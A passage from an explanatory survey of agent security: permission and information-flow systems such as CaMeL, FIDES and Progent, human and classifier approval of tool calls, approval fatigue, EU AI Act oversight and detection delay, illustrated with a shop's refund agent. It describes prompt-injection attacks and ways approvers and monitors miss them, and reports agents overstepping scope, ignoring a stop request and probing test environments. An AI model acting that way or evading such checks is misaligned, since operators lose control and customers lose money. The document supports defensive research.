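ToolFence writes such rules for each task. A model that sees only the user's request and the reviewed list of tools writes the permissions the task needs. Each permission names a tool, when in the task the agent may use it, and how many times. It also requires the value of each sensitive argument either to appear in the user's request or to come from a particular field in the result of a particular earlier call. An ordinary program then checks each proposed call against these permissions and the record of what has happened so far.

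The program reserves one use of a permission before it sends the call. If the call succeeds, it counts the use as spent. If it can confirm that the call never ran, it returns the use. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone finds out whether the call ran. This would have stopped the second payment on ticket 212, where the connection dropped after the first payment had gone through.

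Li and colleagues measured what each kind of rule contributes, using 285 unauthorized calls and 227 authorized ones. The check allowed all 227 authorized calls at every stage of the test.

| What the rules cover | Unauthorised calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| Tool and source of arguments | 81% |
| Tool, source and stage of the work | 41% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 2% |

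The researchers added many of the bad calls themselves, including calls at the wrong stage and repeats of earlier ones. The table therefore shows that the rules catch different things, but not how often each rule would matter in a real attack.

The last 2% were five calls from a single task. The user's request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the account number came from a permitted source. A rule that checks only where a value came from can't catch this, because a permitted source can supply a wrong value.

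### Rules about where data came from

Information-flow control applies the same idea to every piece of data. Each value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it, and that stays with it as the agent copies or combines it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind for agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as using two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. It might handle ticket 212 as follows.

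1. The privileged model receives the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never reads the ticket. From the request alone it writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(212)
order = find_order(ticket.customer_id)
item = ask_quarantined("Which item arrived broken?",
                       ticket.text, one_of=order.items)
issue_refund(order.id, item, order.payment_method)
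```

2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. When it reads the ticket, it stores the customer's message and labels it as coming from the customer. The payment method gets a label showing that it came from the order database.

3. The plan needs to know which item broke, and only the message gives that. The interpreter passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can't send instructions back to the privileged model. In this plan it can only choose an item from the order.

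4. The interpreter stores the answer with the customer's label, because the answer depends on what the customer wrote.

5. Before the refund, the interpreter passes the proposed call, its arguments and their labels to a policy function. The shop's policy might accept a customer's word about which item broke, but require the payment method to come from the order database.

6. The interpreter makes the call if the function allows it, and refuses otherwise.

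Suppose the ticket also asks the agent to send the money to a different card. The privileged model never reads this request, and the plan has no step that would act on it. The quarantined model reads it but can return only the name of an item. A later system, *SPA* (2026), isolates its quarantined model in a similar way. That model's replies must follow a fixed format, and the planner is supposed to include in the format a way to report that the question has no answer.

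The labels protect only what the policy covers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an example e-mail policy that requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient. The paper proves that an attacker can't affect the subject or body of any message that passes the check. But the recipient's address came from an untrusted e-mail, so the attacker may still influence who receives the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plan language inherits some of Python's looser features, and recommends replacing it with one designed for security.

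The plan's greatest weakness is that the privileged model has to write it before anyone has read the ticket. If the manager asks the agent to "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks", the model can't plan the steps without the e-mail.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. Once the model reads an untrusted ticket, everything it decides afterwards may depend on that ticket. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with names, which the model can use in later calls without reading the values themselves.

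FIDES combines labels by simple rules. If an e-mail draws on two documents, then

people who may read the e-mail = readers of document 1 ∩ readers of document 2

people who may have influenced it = writers of document 1 ∪ writers of document 2

Before each tool call, FIDES can check that untrusted text didn't influence the decision to make the call, and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. For example, if the customer and the staff may read an order record, but only the staff may read a supplier's price list, only the staff may receive an e-mail that uses both.

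Sometimes the agent needs information from untrusted text to continue. FIDES can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request. A policy may then accept the answer, because an attacker who controls only a yes or no has much less influence than one who controls free text.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. However, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, and the share of travel tasks fell from 70% to 41%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks under the same policies. Some of the tasks that were no longer completed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

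FIDES also allows some leaks and some manipulation. An outsider who can see which calls the agent makes may be able to infer something about the data behind them. A hostile e-mail can still make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent then sends on.

### Who writes the rules

A business can write rules by hand for an agent that does one routine task. When an assistant does something different for every user, handwritten rules are no longer reliable, so developers have models write the rules from each request.

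In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether

calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

A change that only narrows the agent's authority takes effect automatically, while any other change needs approval. In AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

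A hostile message therefore can't silently give the agent new permissions, even if it fools the model that writes the policies. But the guarantee protects only against added permissions. Suppose the current policy lets the agent send a message to anyone, and an attacker persuades the model to change "anyone" to the attacker's address. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so the change passes, and the agent can no longer send the message to the right person.

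*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen them. The second concern still applies if the operator approves every expansion, as Shi and colleagues did in one test to represent a careless user. The attack success rate in AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. On ASB, another set of attacks, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

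*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does most of the rule-writing before the agent starts. A model drafts rules from the tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. The rules refer to a fixed list of facts about a tool call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A solver searches for any combination of these facts that the rules would permit but that breaks a safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. An administrator reviews the final rules, which then stay fixed.

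While the agent works, a separate step determines the permissions for the user's task, and any tool call outside those permissions fails. A model supplies the facts that have to be read from text, and an ordinary program applies the rules to them. The solver's proof therefore covers the rules but does not show that the model's facts are true. If the model records that a bank account came from the user when it came from an e-mail, the program will correctly apply the rules to a false statement.

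Rules written by models can miss dangerous actions. In robot tasks, AgentSpec rules written by o1 caught 70.96% of dangerous actions, and 95.56% of the actions they flagged were dangerous. Rules can also be too strict. When Zhang and colleagues applied ActGov rules developed for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no rules.

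When a permission is missing, ToolFence has a separate model review it while the agent works. This makes the agent more useful. In one test, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks while under attack, compared with 35.8% without the review. But an attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer may then grant a permission that is too broad.

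### Authority as a set of effects

The systems so far mostly write rules about calls. Wei and Xiong build a formal model on their idea of authority as a set of effects. Each effect records an action, what it acts on, who receives the result and how much is involved, such as "refund up to 18 dollars on this order to this customer". Before the work starts, the operator issues a grant that lists the effects allowed for that task. Each tool has an effect contract, a signed list of everything a call might do. A call may go ahead only if

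effects listed in the call's contract ⊆ effects allowed by the grant

The check refuses any call to a tool that has no contract. A call must also pass checks on obligations, data labels and budgets. Wei and Xiong use these definitions to prove five results, each of which depends on an assumption about the surrounding software.

| Result | Meaning for the shop | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation can't add authority | A helper agent can't issue a refund that the first agent couldn't | Every credential is signed and carries its limits, and software checks them at each call |
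| Data can't widen authority | Nothing in a ticket can add a recipient to the grant | Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel that data can't use, and every call passes the check |
| Every effect that occurs is one the grant allows | A refund can't also cancel a subscription unless the grant permits it | Contracts list every possible effect, and every effect passes the check |
| Shared limits hold | Ten helpers can't together exceed one budget | One ledger reserves money in a single step, refuses requests when it is unavailable, and can resolve unknown outcomes |
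| A chain of checks loses no restriction | "Send this only to Alice" still applies at the mail server | Labels and restrictions keep their exact meaning as they pass between systems |

The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The third result, for example, assumes that a contract lists every effect of a call and that the check allows the call only when the whole contract fits within the grant, so every effect of an allowed call must fit within the grant. The main difficulty is getting an accurate contract for a tool that another company runs. Wei and Xiong expect people to assemble these contracts from documentation, code analysis and observed behavior, and they warn that an incorrect contract silently breaks the guarantee.

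The second result applies to prompt injection. If the grant lets the agent send a summary only to Alice, and a document it reads says "also copy Bob", the check blocks the message to Bob. But if the grant names both Alice and Bob, the document may lead the agent to choose Bob. Hostile text can also affect which permitted actions the agent takes, in what order, and whether it finishes.

Wei and Xiong compared their model with 55 existing systems and found none that covers all of its parts. Without measurements from deployment, the model is mainly useful for identifying which guarantee an operator loses when a particular assumption fails.

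### Protection and lost usefulness

The most useful recent comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran several systems with the same models. These are their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| System | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
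| ActGov | 0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 20.4% | 0% | 0% |

All three systems stop nearly all the attacks, so they differ mainly in how much work the agent can still do. AgentDyn is harder because the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions in other people's messages, which a plan written in advance can't include.

The comparison is set up in a way that favors ActGov. Its rules came from half of the task-attack pairs in each benchmark and the test used the other half, so many of the same tasks may appear in both. Zhang and colleagues also adapted CaMeL to fit their own setup. Li and colleagues, who also have a competing system, found a smaller loss with Qwen3-max. CaMeL completed 43.1% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, against 66.3% with no check, and took 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3. CaMeL clearly makes agents much less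 useful, but how much less depends on who runs the test and with which model.

In tests by Li and colleagues, ToolFence with Qwen3-max cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only two points, to 64.3%, and the average time per task rose to 10.3 seconds. The attack success rate also fell from 40.2% to 4.2% on ASB, and from 38.1% to 6.1% on MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions. The weakest result was on AgentLAB, where an attacker refines an attack that unfolds over many steps, and 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. A score of zero on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence that a system will withstand this kind of sustained attack.

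Newer models also resist simple attacks better without any check, so a check prevents fewer of them. Suppose the shop used ActGov and got the AgentDojo results in the table. The share of tickets the agent completes would fall by 12.3 percentage points, so about 49 more of the shop's 400 tickets would need a clerk, costing 148 dollars at 3 dollars each. If four of the 400 tickets were hostile, the check would prevent about 0.24 successful attacks. It would pay for itself only if a successful attack cost more than about 600 dollars. That is unlikely if the worst outcome is one 50-dollar refund, but very likely if the agent could disclose the customer database.

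These figures are only illustrative, and a customer could reuse a message that worked. A shop that handles one kind of request could also write narrow rules and probably lose far fewer tickets than a general system.

### Two rules for the refund agent

Suppose the shop writes two rules: pay only to the original payment method, and never refund an order twice. The refund call takes an order, an amount and a destination. A program could enforce the rules like this:

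```
when the agent proposes issue_refund(order, amount, destination):
    if destination is not the payment method on the order record: block
    if the order is marked "reserved" or "refunded": block
    mark the order "reserved" and run the call
        if it succeeded: mark the order "refunded"
        if it did not run: remove the mark
        if unknown: keep "reserved" and ask the payment service
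```

The program looks up the payment method itself. If a ticket asks for the money to go to a new card and the agent agrees, the destination won't match that method and the program blocks the call. Removing the destination from the tool would be simpler still, because the agent then couldn't choose the wrong one.

By Schneider's theorem, a monitor can enforce the second rule, but it needs a record of earlier refunds. On ticket 212, the program marks the order as reserved and sends the refund, and then the connection drops. When the agent tries again, the program finds the mark and blocks the second payment. As with the spending cap, the program has to check and mark the order in a single step.

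Both rules also block some legitimate refunds. A customer may have closed the card she paid with. If her second mug turns out to be cracked a week later, the shop owes her another refund on the same order. A rule of one refund per item would allow this, but the program would have to track items.

Now suppose both mugs arrived intact, but the customer writes that one is broken and that a manager has already approved a full refund. The agent believes her and makes a single refund of 41 dollars to her original card. The refund satisfies both rules, but the shop has lost the money because of a false claim.

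A third rule could limit the refund to the price of the item she names, which would reduce the loss to 18 dollars. But no rule about the payment can establish whether the mug broke, because the only evidence is the customer's message. Labels don't solve this either. If the policy refuses every refund that depends on a customer's message, the shop can't pay any claims. If it accepts a yes or no from a quarantined model, the customer can influence only that answer, but it determines whether she gets the money. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from what Progent can prevent, since the agent does only what its task requires. To catch the false claim, someone or something has to judge the claim itself, for example by examining a photograph of the mug.

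## Approval of actions by people and by other models

The manager could judge the claim about the broken mug herself. Many harnesses allow this by pausing before certain tool calls, showing the proposed call to a person, and running it only if the person agrees. In some newer products, a second model decides instead. Either way, the shop gains control only if the approver stops the calls that shouldn't run and lets the others through.

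### What an approver needs

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty of supervising automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. But people can't watch for long when almost nothing happens (Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour), and an operator who rarely does the work by hand loses the skill to take over. When a computer decides faster or from more data than a person can handle, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

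*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control and deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires that one can trace an outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

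Clicking "approve" may satisfy neither condition. If the manager approves a 41-dollar refund without seeing the order, the payment doesn't respond to the shop's reason for paying, which was one broken mug, and nobody understood what the agent was about to do. A refund tool that looks up the price itself partly satisfies the tracking condition, even if nobody approves each refund.

Approval counts as control only if the approver has information, time, competence and the power to refuse. The time needed is easy to underestimate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action of a simulated personal assistant spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the manager could approve 400 refunds in 53 minutes. If she needs two minutes to compare each photograph with the order, the 400 refunds would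 take more than 13 hours.

A competent approver has to understand the tools as well as the mugs. A manager who doesn't know that a refund call without an amount refunds the whole order can't recognize a missing amount as a mistake. The approver must also be able to refuse in practice. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets has a milder version of the same problem, because refusing costs her money.

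### Seeing the effect of an action

An approver can read the whole text of a command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval for everything. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

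For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives a second model a short report of what changed. The second model then decides whether to keep or discard the result.

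With a report of the command's observed effects, the approving model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. A report of predicted effects reduced harm about as much, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins, the same share as with no report. Because Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the text didn't reveal which were dangerous, these figures don't measure how often ordinary commands hide harmful effects. They suggest that a suspicious approver without evidence mostly obstructs harmless work.

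The shop can't try out a refund in a sealed copy, because the payment service lies outside it. But its refund tool could work out the consequences before requesting approval. If the manager sees "Refund 41 dollars for two mugs and postage" instead of a bare call with a payment number, she has a chance to notice that the customer complained about only one mug. The harness must then execute exactly what she approved, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work showing that the approved action and the executed one can differ.

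### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of this question so far, covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

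Claude estimated these figures by judging each call from its context. It often detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for involvement as upper bounds. Being involved "in some way" is also much weaker than approving the action. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most things. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer, which the refund agent sends on almost every ticket. By that measure, about a third of the shop's calls would be irreversible.

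A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is consistent with people giving up on step-by-step approval as the number of steps grows.

Supervision also changes with experience. New users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

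That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that people step in at the right moments. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stepping in also works only if the person can react before the damage is done, and at PocketOS the damage happened too quickly.

### Approval fatigue

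People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users' settings are more informative. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed all permission checks or told the product not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

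Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely practitioners examined a request depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command before it made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that runs longer without interruption is worth more to its customers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one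 permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%. A second check by a person in this condition would therefore have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

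The testers had less reason to care than a developer whose own database is at risk, and they were working on unfamiliar code. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers remained after 50 prompts, since the fastest would see the most. Still, such a low catch rate is hard to explain away when the commands were chosen to be obvious.

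The company found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

Human approvers look much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised 18 actions over a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped these seven 59.6% of the time and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

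The experiment's design helps explain why they did better than the professional testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave them a reason to keep reading. The result may therefore be close to the best a casual approver can do, yet about 40% of the unwanted actions still went through.

Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until they were asked. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped fewer unwanted actions than the people who reviewed every action by hand.

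### How the automatic approver works

In Claude Code's automatic mode, ordinary rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as a separate model that decides in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks the action when uncertain. The second reconsiders only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before answering.

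The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier calls, which might contain an outsider's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching agents that went too far. Without them, though, it can't check some facts. For example, if an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier may not know whose job it is.

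A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, so the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness escalates to a person.

Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 from real work) | Dangerous actions missed (52 from real work) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
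| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only about nine actions, so the true rate could reasonably be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

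The company has since improved the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial examples used to attack it by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety problems. In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against current Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

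### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Automatic approval does much worse when a request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old code branches. Automatic mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 19.8% of legitimate actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

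Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked more than a third of the actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. For the actions it did check, the miss rate was still 70.3%. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the company's figure of 17%, because they chose tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets sit side by side, and such tasks are less common in ordinary work.

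A later test on the same tasks explains much of the failure. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the approving models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. But for 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files but meant only her own. They then added a sentence stating the limits and had the same models judge the same actions again.

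| Approving model in | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs slightly from the earlier figures because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Cursor, which tests its own automatic reviewer with repeated runs, found that such inconsistency usually means the policy or prompt is underspecified.)

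Stronger models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's approving model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 actions to 1 because the new model refused to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In the misses that remained after the researchers stated the limits, Codex's reviewer had often identified the action as unauthorised but approved it because the damage looked small.

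The most useful result came from rerunning the whole tasks with the limits stated in the request. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the approvers had nothing to catch. The added limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real manager will forget some of her own. But writing "only orders from the last 30 days" once is far easier than spotting the out-of-scope actions among 400 approval prompts.

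The best argument for a human approver is that the manager who made the request knows what she meant, even if she didn't say it. No model can recover that from the request alone. A stranger hired to approve refunds wouldn't know it either, and might miss the same problems as the classifier.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

An approver's error rates mean little without the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Then

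dangerous actions caught = 10 × (1 − miss rate)

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × false-block rate

| Approver, with rates from | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Anthropic's launch figures | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Classifier, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 1.9 | 8.1 | about 1,980 |
| People, Anthropic's August test | 1.4 | 8.6 | not reported |
| People, Yan's experiment | 6.0 | 4.0 | about 590 |

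Only the first row's false-block rate comes from ordinary work. The ambiguous tasks were full of harmless actions that resembled forbidden ones, so a business shouldn't expect 1,980 false blocks in 10,000 routine calls. The miss rates are more worrying, because a business may not know which of its requests are ambiguous.

Even with the launch figures, the classifier blocks about 48 of 10,000 actions, and about 8 of those blocks, or one in six, are correct. The other 40 are a minor disruption if the agent usually just tries another way.

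The harness could instead pass all 48 to a person. She would find a dangerous action in one prompt out of six rather than one in 1,000, so she would have more reason to read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that attention is limited, and that a system that asks a person about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. That result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people.

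But asking a person also lets her approve what the classifier had blocked. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. At that rate, only about 4.5 of the 8.3 dangerous actions the classifier catches would stay blocked. For the most harmful actions, it may be safer to keep the block in place unless the person makes a deliberate effort to lift it. Claude Code now does this by blocking attempts to send secrets outside the company unless the user leaves automatic mode or runs the command herself.

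None of these tests involved refunds, so a shop that wants a model to approve them would have to measure the model's error rates on the shop's own tickets. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents to them, but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Some of that difference is unrelated to safety, because people often reject a plan when they want a different design. The difference still shows that people read plans. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and is written in the terms the person uses to think about the job.

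A plan can also reveal a problem that no single step contains. The manager might reasonably let the agent copy customers' addresses into a spreadsheet, and an hour later let it share that spreadsheet with a delivery company. Together, the two steps disclose every customer's address to the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge whether to approve an action may not be in the action itself.

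However, a plan written before the agent has read the tickets, as in CaMeL, can't include a decision on whether the mug on ticket 212 is broken. The agent may also depart from the plan, so approval gives the person little control unless fixed rules limit the agent to what they approved. And approving a bad plan affects all 400 tickets, whereas a mistake in approving a single action affects only one.

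The shop should probably have the manager approve the plan and its limits, then ask her again only about refunds that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar arrangement, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to a person. The paper also warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A customer who could make the agent ask 50 pointless questions before the one that matters would be exploiting the decline that the August test measured.

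The shop can check whether its manager is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the items a person reviews. If the shop adds 20 wrong refunds to her queue over a month, with payment disabled, and she stops 12, she probably catches between 39% and 78% of such errors. This estimate is rough, but far better than assuming she catches everything. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and not letting anyone review an approval they would benefit from. If she also decides some tickets entirely by hand, she is less likely to lose the skill that Bainbridge worried about.

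### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

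- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't otherwise require a person to approve each action.

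These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The duties will apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that rejected job applicants or loan requests would fall in the first.

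The list covers most of what an approver needs, including the power to refuse, but it doesn't mention time. Its treatment of automation bias is also rather weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider has little say over how many prompts an employer gives one reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a regulator would have to decide whether a reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions counts as effective.

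## Detecting, stopping and undoing a harmful chain

Even an attentive reviewer lets some harmful actions through. The damage then depends mainly on how long the agent runs before someone notices and how much of its work the operator can reverse.

### Detection delay

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, then

damage = harm per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until its actions stop)

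Suppose the refund agent handles one ticket a minute and pays 41 dollars each time it owes 18. If an automatic alert stops it after ten minutes, the shop has lost 230 dollars. Someone who checks the account every hour would find the problem after at most 60 tickets, with a loss of up to 1,380 dollars. If nobody looks until the evening, the agent has finished all 400 tickets and the shop has lost 9,200 dollars.

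Real delays vary much more than this. The PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds, whereas Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip. Anyone reading a daily list of submitted forms could have found the tip much sooner.

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it added a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags one of these, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a similar classifier for its training environments, modified so that training wouldn't encourage models to evade it. It extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents.

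This reduces the delay to less than a single action, but only for the behavior the classifier looks for. The model that sent the police tip was supposed to be on the web and wasn't trying to escape, so an escape detector might not have stopped it. Anthropic asks its outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, which is a better basis for judging an action. A monitor for the refund agent would likewise need the returns policy and the order, because a 41-dollar refund doesn't look suspicious on its own. The shop could also compare each day's refunds with the prices of the goods customers reported broken, which would reveal a pattern of overpayment that no single ticket shows.

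### What continues after the agent stops

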